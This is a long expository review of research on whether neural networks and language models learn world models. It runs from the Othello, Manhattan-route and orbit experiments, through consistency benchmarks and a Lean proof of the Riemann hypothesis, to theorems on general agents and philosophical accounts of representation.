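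Vafa and colleagues conclude that an incoherent map makes a model fragile. The table only partly supports this. The maps implied by all three networks were incoherent, but the network trained on random routes handled detours almost perfectly until they became very frequent. A simpler explanation for the other two networks' trouble with detours is that they had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, because a car following the shortest path never has to. There were also far more random routes, 91 million compared with 2.9 million. Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on random games passed the new tests and kept making legal moves after the researchers forced odd moves on it, while a network trained on championship games failed at both.

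Training also affects how coherent a network's model of the world is. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several coming steps at once, which makes the internal states for different histories more similar when those histories lead to the same future. But if A leads to C and then E, and B leads to D and then E, the network also starts to predict a move from A to D that was absent from its training data. Adding a penalty that ties each prediction to the internal state the network later reaches reduced these impossible shortcuts on the Manhattan routes and made the network better at handling disruptions. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from training on one step at a time and is not inherent to transformers.

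The 2024 study also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 21 per cent. The best of the eight models tested scored 53 per cent.

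### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

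A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should quickly learn anything else that depends on them. The researchers therefore trained it a little further to give the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the network's estimates for the other points were poor. They then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's estimates produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance to the sun makes no difference at all. When a simple statistical method received the true masses, positions and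 velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its estimates all five times.

One might object that the network could hardly have learned about a planet's mass, because a planet's path reveals almost nothing about it. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two of the true forces from each test system, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

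The network may have had some other model, perhaps one of ellipses, like Kepler's. The experiment shows that a network can predict very accurately without having the model a physicist would use.

The researchers also tested three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most of the estimates were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training data, and the models had learned it in some form, but they did not apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers.

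### Counting pulleys

A pulley system with a mechanical advantage of 4 lets someone lift a weight with a quarter of the force, but they have to pull four times as much rope. Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people picture machines. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4 the code for drawing pulley diagrams, but not the diagrams themselves.

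In the first experiment, the models estimated the mechanical advantage of the pulley systems in 810 diagrams, five times each. The true values ran from 1 to 5, and the models were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Still, their estimates tended to rise with the true value. The estimates depended mostly on the number of pulleys, and hardly at all on irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope or the height of the ceiling. Counting pulleys is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails when an extra pulley only changes the direction of the rope.

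Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts and asked the models which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 81 per cent of the time, though their reasons were often wrong. GPT-4's stated reason for one correct choice was that the working system had more pulleys, but both had three.

For the last experiment, the researchers replaced the jumble with a system that looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 51 per cent for the two models still available. GPT-4o scored 55 per cent, slightly better than chance, so they checked whether it got the same pairs right when left and right were swapped. It did not, which suggests that it had not understood any of the pairs.

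This looks very like a bag of heuristics. Robertson and Wolff conclude, more mildly, that the language models had an approximate model of the machines that was too coarse to show how the parts connect. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because noticing a jumble takes only a crude sense of order. The results are also harder to interpret because the machines were presented as drawing code, so the language models had to work out from coordinates which rope touched which pulley. People might have done badly at that too, but Robertson and Wolff did not test any.

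### Seventeen million lines without a contradiction

By late 2026 language models had done mathematics that is hard to reconcile with their having only a collection of rules of thumb. Working with Claude, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. OpenAI had already released a solution in September to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

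The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, rather than a similar but easier statement. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks covered all 175,187 modules of the code.

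Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow, so the finished text is consistent on a far larger scale than any of the tests above required. Claude also had no earlier proof to copy. This is strong evidence against the view that language models succeed only when a task is close to their training examples.

The proof is weaker evidence that Claude itself is consistent. Lean can reject bad attempts during the work as well as at the end, and a finished proof does not show how many there were. The taxi networks had no such check on whether a street existed. With a reliable checker, even a model that often contradicts itself can produce a flawless proof, as long as enough of its attempts are good. The checker doesn't explain where the good attempts came from, though, because there are far too many possible proofs to find one by luck. Marcus points out that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and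 that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics, but neither point makes the proof less coherent.

### An exam of easy questions

Four days after the announcement, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test on which models of the same generation still made mistakes. It has questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

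The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in all. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that had a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get sixteen right in a row only

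0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61 per cent

of the time. The top five did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions, which they got wrong again and again. A fall from 97 to 86 per cent therefore isn't a sign of incoherence in itself. Where the errors occurred is more informative. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on exactly one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. If it had lacked the skill, it should have failed on the others as well. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

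About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. These errors are weak evidence about whether a model's view of the world is consistent, because a model with a consistent view could still misread a picture. Stronger evidence comes from the 8 per cent of wrong answers in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. A system that relied on surface statistics would make these kinds of errors.

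The scores also do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the questions were not chosen because those particular models got them wrong.

### From brittle to empty

A system that fails when a question is rephrased may still have a world model. Marcus and other sceptics often argue from failures like these that it has none, because a system with a model would give the right answer however someone phrased the question. But that is true only of a complete and accurate model that the system uses every time. The system's model may cover only part of the subject, or the system may have a good model and fail to use it.

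People are brittle too. In Kelly and colleagues' study, four people answered each original question, and even on questions that at least three of them got right, only 91 per cent of individual answers were correct. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries. If their errors were independent, people with 91 per cent accuracy would get sixteen right in a row about a fifth of the time, though real errors are probably not independent. People and models also found different questions hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and counting objects was one of their best tasks, though the models were weak at it.

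People's errors are not all momentary lapses either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people had low accuracy on everyday reasoning questions. To check whether this was just noise, the study tested another 70 people and later repeated the questions they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first. If failing such questions showed that a system had no model of the world, many people would have none.

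Go provides a cleaner counterexample. Robertson and Wolff mention an experiment in which simple tactics that would not beat a human amateur defeated superhuman Go programs. Such programs keep an exact record of the board and use the rules to look ahead, so they have a world model of the game in the strong sense. They were brittle because they misjudged certain positions.

A partial model of an Othello board can fail at some tasks and still help with others. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The boards often had errors, but the legal moves on them were frequently the same as on the real board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves, but not enough for the new task. The researchers also trained a transformer to say whether Black or White had more discs. It was right 96 per cent of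 the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75 per cent if it had not. Vafa and colleagues stress how far such networks fall short of the true board, but learning to predict moves would not have given the transformer this advantage if it had taught it nothing about the board.

A model sometimes works out the right answer step by step and then writes a different one. In the Google study, this happened in a third of the cases where a model got a simple text procedure wrong.

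Brittleness still counts against the claim that language models answer every question from one complete model. The pattern of errors can be more informative than their number. The Manhattan maps are good evidence of a distorted model because random errors at the same rate produced a much better map. Without a similar comparison, a wrong answer about a coffee mug is very weak evidence.

### Predictions that have been overtaken

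Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. Their estimate was about nine years too late. Anyone who predicted that systems trained mainly on text would never do original mathematics was also wrong, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance.

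Predictions that language models would keep failing at simple tasks involving words and symbols also look wrong now. In the Google study, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98 per cent of the mathematical and rule-following families on the sixteen-answer test, and 111 of the 132 errors in simple text procedures came from the smallest models. The pulley scores and GPT-4's results on the seating puzzles date from the same period as the failures that prompted those predictions, so they are a poor guide to what current models would do.

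So far, models have remained unreliable on some easy questions, as predicted, but they are improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 50 per cent on the sixteen-answer test in version 5.1 and 74 per cent in version 5.2. Progress has been slower on visual questions. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency on mathematical questions from 55 to 98 per cent, but on visual questions only from 67 to 70 per cent.

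## Does competent behaviour require a world model?

Brooks treated the need for models as an engineering question, which researchers would answer by building robots and seeing how far they got. Others have looked for a proof. A proof could cover every agent that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has built.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to turn model-making "from optional to compulsory". They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In their theory, each outcome depends on an event in a system and on the regulator's response to it. The best regulators make the outcomes vary least. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

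Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each event. Suppose a regulator sometimes opens a blind on cloudy days and sometimes leaves it shut, so the room is sometimes bright and sometimes dark. The outcomes would vary less if it more often chose the response that gives the more common outcome, so it isn't one of the best regulators. A best regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only if the outcome stays the same. The simplest one leaves out this needless variation and follows a rule that assigns one action to each event. They called this regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping".

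A model in this sense may contain no information. For example, a blind that is always shut keeps a photographer's darkroom dark in all weathers. The entropy is zero, and the rule assigns the action "shut" to both sun and rain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and deny that following a fixed rule is meaningful evidence of a model.

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates what they proved. They admitted that a needlessly complicated regulator could be just as successful without being a model. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, got stuck on their paper because it does not state its assumptions and conclusion clearly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), by some of the researchers behind Othello-GPT, says the theorem's premises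 are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) defends the claim that every good regulator has a model by redefining what it means to have one. Under its definition, the model may be trivial, and it is part of one way an observer can choose to describe the regulator. Brooks could accept that, since he thought representations existed only in the eye of the observer.

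### What a general agent must know

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result by assuming much more about the agent. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always has at least two actions available. If it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can observe the state completely and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities. It is a world model in the stronger sense because anyone who had it could simulate the environment.

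The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. Going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher has a depth of 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

Even the best possible agent sometimes fails through bad luck, so Richens and colleagues compare other agents with it. An agent with a failure rate of δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best agent's probability of success. If the best agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time.

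The theorem concerns the agent's policy, which here depends on its goal as well as its situation. From the policy alone, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The model's error shrinks as the agent fails less often or masters deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. But it can be ignorant of very rare transitions, because a small error in a transition's probability may still be large relative to that probability.

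### Reading a probability from an agent's bets

Suppose a robot's world has two states, the hall and the kitchen, and the robot can push the door between them or wait. The door sticks, so a push from the hall gets the robot into the kitchen with probability 0.75. Researchers can discover this probability even if they can't look inside the robot.

They give the robot a goal with two alternatives. If it pushes first, it succeeds if at most k of its next ten pushes from the hall get it through the door. If it waits first, it succeeds if more than k do. The robot cannot influence how often the door sticks, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. Its first move shows which one it chose.

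| k | Chance that at most k pushes work | Chance that more than k work | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | Wait |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | Wait |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Push |

The researchers raise k from zero until the robot switches from waiting to pushing. The best robot switches at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10 = 0.8. If the goal involves a hundred pushes, it switches at k = 75, which gives an estimate of 0.75. They need only the first move each time, so the robot never has to carry out the rest of the plan.

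The estimate is less precise for a robot with a failure rate of 0.5. When k is 7, waiting and pushing are so close that the robot can choose either. When k is 6 it must wait, because pushing would give it a 22 per cent chance of success and it needs at least 39 per cent. When k is 8 it must push. It therefore switches from waiting to pushing at 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.7 or 0.8.

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push and each result counts as a step and the first move adds one more. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.14 for the best robot. With a hundred pushes, the limit is 0.04, or 0.06 for a robot with a failure rate of 0.5. The researchers can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

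Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model does not help this robot. The theorem already assumes that the robot sees the complete state of the world at every step. The robot must still know how often a push works, and it must commit to a choice before trying the door.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem does not allow. However, the researchers had built these agents around an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model. It provides no evidence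 that agents built without a world model acquire one.

### One-step goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if all its goals end at the next step. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce each outcome. Suppose pushing a door and leaning on it work equally often. The agent can then choose perfectly without knowing whether they work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, and we can't infer the rate from its choices.

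Herbert, the can collector, is close to this case. Its errand took many steps, but each behaviour only had to respond correctly to the sensors at that moment. A simpler reason the main theorem does not apply to Herbert is that it had only one errand. Nobody could ask it to fetch a can from a particular office or avoid a particular door. Toto, by contrast, had many possible destinations, and it had a map.

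These results support Brooks's view of simple creatures but count against his hope of explaining all of human intelligence in the same way. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents". This is right if "model-free" means that the trained agent has no world model. But engineers also use the term for training methods that don't include a model, and the theorem does not rule those out. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues learned something about the layout of houses although nobody had given them a map or required them to build one.

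### Agents that survive changes

An earlier theorem concerns changes to the environment rather than new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps its failure rate low across a large set of such changes. The intuition, according to *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that the agent's success depends on some factors, which in turn depend on others. If any of these factors may be changed, the agent has to know how each affects the next.

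An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in an unchanging one. Suppose a warning light in a boiler room comes on whenever the pressure is high. As long as nobody touches the light, an agent can pursue any goal in the room without knowing whether the pressure controls the light or the light controls the pressure. If someone removes the bulb, an agent that thinks the light controls the pressure will conclude that the boiler is safe, even when the pressure is high.

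### Hidden states and odd goals

The 2025 theorem applies only when the agent can observe everything, which real agents can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents with incomplete information and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose its first move by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing but always gives at least half the best possible chance of success on these bets.

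Cifuentes points out that the extension to incomplete information depends on goals that refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would fail, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could do perfectly while knowing nothing about that world.

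Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has a more useful result for agents with limited senses. Recall the robot that had to find an unlit lamp in a dark room. Suppose it must bet on whether it will find the lamp by going left, and the answer is yes 90 per cent of the time after one history and 10 per cent after the other. If its internal state is the same in both cases, it must bet in the same way, and it will win half its bets on average. The best robot would win 90 per cent. The shortfall is

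1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 44 per cent

Any robot that does better than this must have something inside it that differs between the two histories. Clark and Toribio reached the same conclusion informally, but Nayebi shows how well a robot must do before this difference is necessary. His results require only a low average failure rate, so they hold even if an agent fails completely at a few tasks. He also proves that even perfect bets of this kind may reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. To find the probability itself, researchers have to offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds.

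Another objection is that the theorem may seem to assume what it sets out to prove, because of the goals it uses. Nobody trains a robot to get through a door at most seven times out of ten, and being good at such bets is almost the same as knowing the probability. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other tasks would probably work as well. Cifuentes strengthens the reply with goals that have just two plain alternatives, such as getting through the door several times in a row or failing once. If a robot prefers four successes in a row to one failure, but one failure to five successes in a row, its choices imply that its probability of getting through is between 0.72 and 0.76. Choosing between two risky plans is an ordinary part of acting well, so the theorem doesn't simply assume its conclusion. But the agent must choose well at every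 depth up to n, on goals that somebody else sets. An animal that pursues a few goals of its own might never face most of these choices.

### In the policy or in the agent?

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The distinction matters because a policy is just the complete list of what the agent would do. A robot could work from an enormous table that gives the correct first move for every goal. The researchers could recover the figure of 0.75 from this table, but no entry in it stands for how often the door sticks. The robot would have the information, but it would have no state that it uses because that state carries the information.

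No real robot could work like this. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would soon be too big to store. A real agent has to generate its choices from something much smaller. A record of how often the door opens would be enough, but rules of thumb might also be enough for the goals the agent usually faces.

The recovery procedure avoids one weakness of probes because it does not learn from labelled examples. It works the same way for every agent that meets the conditions. It therefore gives researchers good reason to expect the information to be somewhere in a capable agent's activations, but they still need interventions to find out whether the agent uses that information.

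### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

A language model that operates a computer or a robot resembles the agents in these theorems in one important way, because people can give it almost any goal in words. It fits the other conditions less well. It can see only part of a company's files or a website's database, which other people keep changing. It also has no guaranteed failure rate. If it repeatedly fails at one easy task, as even the best models did in Kelly and colleagues' study, its failure rate on that goal is close to 1 and the original guarantee no longer holds. Nayebi's average-case version is more relevant, although it covers only the kinds of task on which the agent does well.

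*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a set of aims stated in language must have a partial world model, one that predicts the results of the actions relevant to those aims. For example, a robot arm must predict what will happen if it tries to pick up a block within its reach, but it need not predict everything else on the table.

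Khetarpal and colleagues also found that language models are poor at simulating a whole environment. When they used one to plan for a robot arm, the arm did better if they restricted the predictions to actions that were likely to work. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what would happen after each of its actions, without telling it whether it had completed any task. The model's scores then rose by 19.6 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and by 6.9 points on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Better prediction evidently made it a better agent, which suggests that it had been acting with an incomplete model of what its actions would do.

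### What a perfect predictor must track

Language models train mostly by predicting text rather than acting, and a parallel argument applies to prediction. Suppose a machine prints a string of As and Bs and has two hidden modes. In one mode it prints A 80 per cent of the time, and in the other 20 per cent. After each letter, it has a 10 per cent chance of changing mode.

A perfect predictor can't see the mode, but it can work out how likely each one is. It begins at 50 per cent. If the first letter is A, the chance that the machine was in the A-heavy mode rises to 80 per cent, and allowing for a possible change brings it down to 74. Another A raises the figure to 84 per cent, so the chance that the third letter is A is

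0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 70 per cent

If the first two letters are B then A, the same calculation gives 54 per cent. Both strings end in A, but a predictor that treated them alike would be wrong about at least one. To be perfectly accurate, a predictor must track the probability of each hidden mode, or something equivalent. Statisticians call these probabilities a belief state.

The general theory behind this argument is computational mechanics, which groups histories together when they have the same possible futures with the same probabilities. A perfect predictor must at least tell these groups apart. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* uses the theory to update Conant and Ashby's paper.

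*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Adam Shai and colleagues, tested the idea on small transformers. One of the machines they used to generate strings had three hidden states. A belief about which state the machine is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. When the researchers plotted the belief that a perfect predictor would have after every possible string, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They then trained a transformer on the machine's strings, with no information about the hidden states, and looked for a weighted sum of its activations that would place each string at the correct point in the triangle. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal. The transformer predicted better as its activations matched the fractal more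 closely.

This is impressive because the researchers derived such an intricate pattern from theory before looking for it. But the weighted sum is a linear probe, so the picture does not show that the transformer uses the information. The theoretical argument also has a gap for transformers. Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next letter and differ only about later ones. A transformer can look back over the whole string at every step, so it could wait to distinguish such beliefs until the difference affected its next prediction. Shai and colleagues found that their transformers' activations contained information about the later letters anyway.

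Sutskever's claim that predicting text well requires a model of the world is this argument applied to human writers. The hidden states are whatever affects the next word, including what the writer knows and what has happened in the story. A perfect predictor would have to track all of it, but only as far as it makes a difference to the text. For example, Vafa and colleagues' network could predict orbits without Newton's law because the shape of an orbit determines where the planet will go next. Real language models are also far from perfect predictors. If two situations rarely occur, or lead to nearly the same words, confusing them barely affects a model's average accuracy, so we should expect its world model to be accurate in some places and missing in others.

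## Do the structures found inside language models count as representations?

Brooks wrote that representations "appear only in the eye or mind of the observer". Herbert, the can-collecting robot from his laboratory, supported this view because it seemed to have a map but its program contained none. Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the game Othello, is a harder case. Researchers can read from its activations whether the disc on square D5 belongs to the player about to move. When they edit the activations so that the disc changes sides, the network's predicted moves change to fit the altered board. People accept these results but disagree about whether the activations represent the disc, and the answer depends partly on what they require of a representation.

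We can apply the main standards to this square and, for contrast, to a sonar reading that made Brooks's robot Allen move away from whatever returned the echo.

### Information, use and error

By the loosest standard, a structure represents something if it carries information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that there is no special barrier to language models representing the world by this standard. The D5 activations and Allen's reading both meet it, but so does smoke, which carries information about fire.

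Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes a stricter test. A pattern of activations represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the feature. The D5 activations clearly meet the first two criteria, since a probe can read the disc from them and editing them changes the model's moves.

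The third criterion is harder to establish. Millière and Buckner describe a way to check whether a system's own mistakes come from misrepresentation. Suppose Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move. If a probe finds the wrong owner for a disc that matters to the move, and correcting that disc also corrects the prediction, then the network probably misrepresented the board. If the probe finds the correct board, the mistake arose elsewhere. The published experiments instead inserted a false disc, and the network's predictions changed to match. This shows that a false board state would cause wrong predictions, but not that the network's ordinary mistakes arise this way. A wrong probe reading doesn't establish misrepresentation either, because the probe may have misread a square that the network represented correctly.

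Allen's reading meets all three criteria, because it carried information about an obstacle, steered the robot and could be wrong. If someone had corrected a false reading, Allen would have turned.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria show only that a system represents something for a particular task, which makes the result less general. For example, Claude relied on its internal state for "Spanish" to name an author who wrote in the same language as a passage, but not to continue the passage. On Harding's account, Claude represented the language for the first task but not for the second. That describes the experiment well, but it doesn't establish what Claude represents in general.

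### Learned, emergent and causal

Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who all worked on Othello-GPT, proposed a different standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They had seen heated arguments whose subject was unclear, and they wanted a definition researchers could test.

Their definition compares two ways of finding something out. One is to look at the world directly, for example by looking at D5 and noting whose disc is there. Call this φ. The other goes through the network. Some process α turns the world into an input, which here means writing down the moves. The network's early layers f turn the input into activations, and a probe g reads the activations. The network contains a world model if both ways give the same answer, at least approximately:

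φ(world) = g(f(α(world)))

Both φ and g have to be simple, or the probe could be doing the work itself.

This would still include some trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if changing it predictably changes some aspect of the output.

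D5 does well on all of these. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so its owner is hard to read from the list of moves, and even nonlinear probes did badly on an untrained copy of the network. The output doesn't reveal every disc's owner either, because different boards can allow the same moves. The edits show that the model is causal, but it is not "causally complete", because the output also depends on simpler cues late in the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will ever find a complete world model in ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect at most "local" models, which matter only for some inputs.

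The "learned" condition casts doubt on a better-known result. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to find latitudes and longitudes in the activations of Llama-2. But simple counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough map of the world, and a weighted sum can extract it. The map may therefore have already been in the text, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that showing the network learned it would take more work. A probe's success is weaker evidence of a map in Llama-2 than it seems, though Llama-2 may still have one.

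Allen's sonar reading fails the "learned" condition because the robot receives the distance to a chair as input. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to compute who owns D5. The definition was meant for neural networks, but it captures this real difference between the two cases.

### Cheap correspondences

Another family of theories bases representation on a match between relations inside the system and relations outside it. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are very easy to find. Neurons differ slightly in colour, so someone could probably pair a few of them with nearby villages so that darker neurons matched larger villages. Those colours wouldn't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Even relations the brain does respond to might happen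 to match something irrelevant. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the match wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

Williams therefore holds that a correspondence counts as a representation only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well those relations match the external ones.

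In Othello-GPT, the relevant relations are between squares. A move is legal only if it traps an opponent's disc in a line between two of the player's own. When researchers flip the disc on D5, the network changes which moves it treats as legal on other squares. Its processing is therefore sensitive to where D5 lies relative to other squares, and it predicts legal moves only as long as those relations match the board. Millière and Buckner call the network a paradigmatic case of a world model in the minimal sense, but add that there is no evidence that it uses the board to play out future moves.

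Allen also passes, which is a problem for Brooks. The robot had a crude map of its surroundings, which it replaced every second. Its twelve sonars formed a ring, so neighbouring readings corresponded to neighbouring directions, and a nearer object gave a stronger push. If someone had swapped the wires of two sonars, Allen would have dodged the wrong way.

Williams cites an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that a model answered a question about the capital of Poland by adding a particular vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was about to answer "China", it tended to answer "Beijing". This had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the same operation took the model from country to capital each time. The result leaves open whether the vector corresponds to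 a relation between countries and cities or to one between their names.

### The world or the words?

Williams uses an example to show that we can't say what a state represents until we know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone reports it, and a language model continues to answer "Warsaw". The answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

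One way to tell whether a system has failed is to look at how it came to behave as it does. A frog that snaps at a bee has failed, for example, because snapping evolved to catch flies. The first stage of a language model's training rewards probable text, so if a false sentence is the most probable one, this stage strengthens the model's tendency to write it.

A model trained only in this way could still represent the world in order to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from a country's true capital and then choose a wrong answer. Williams proposes a test for this. Writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital, so the word statistics would link Australia more strongly to the wrong city. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the facts more closely, then adjust them to match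 the word statistics instead, and see which change improves its predictions more.

Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the country each city was in. But Williams points out that they did not try the same thing with word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

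The same doubt arises about D5. Its activations might be about a disc, or about a kind of move list that certain moves can follow. In ordinary games the two always occur together, because the moves determine the board. But the network's predictions also fitted edited boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach, which favours the disc interpretation. This result tells us less about whether a model can represent Poland, because the discs in these games were items in a program that followed the rules of Othello, not physical objects.

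### What human judgements add

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version 2026) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model trained only on text can represent the world. To represent something in the world, they say, an internal state must carry information about it, and training or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information.

They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. People write about dogs and rainstorms because they encounter them, so text carries information about both. Most people also know about quarks and ancient cities only indirectly, through books and teachers.

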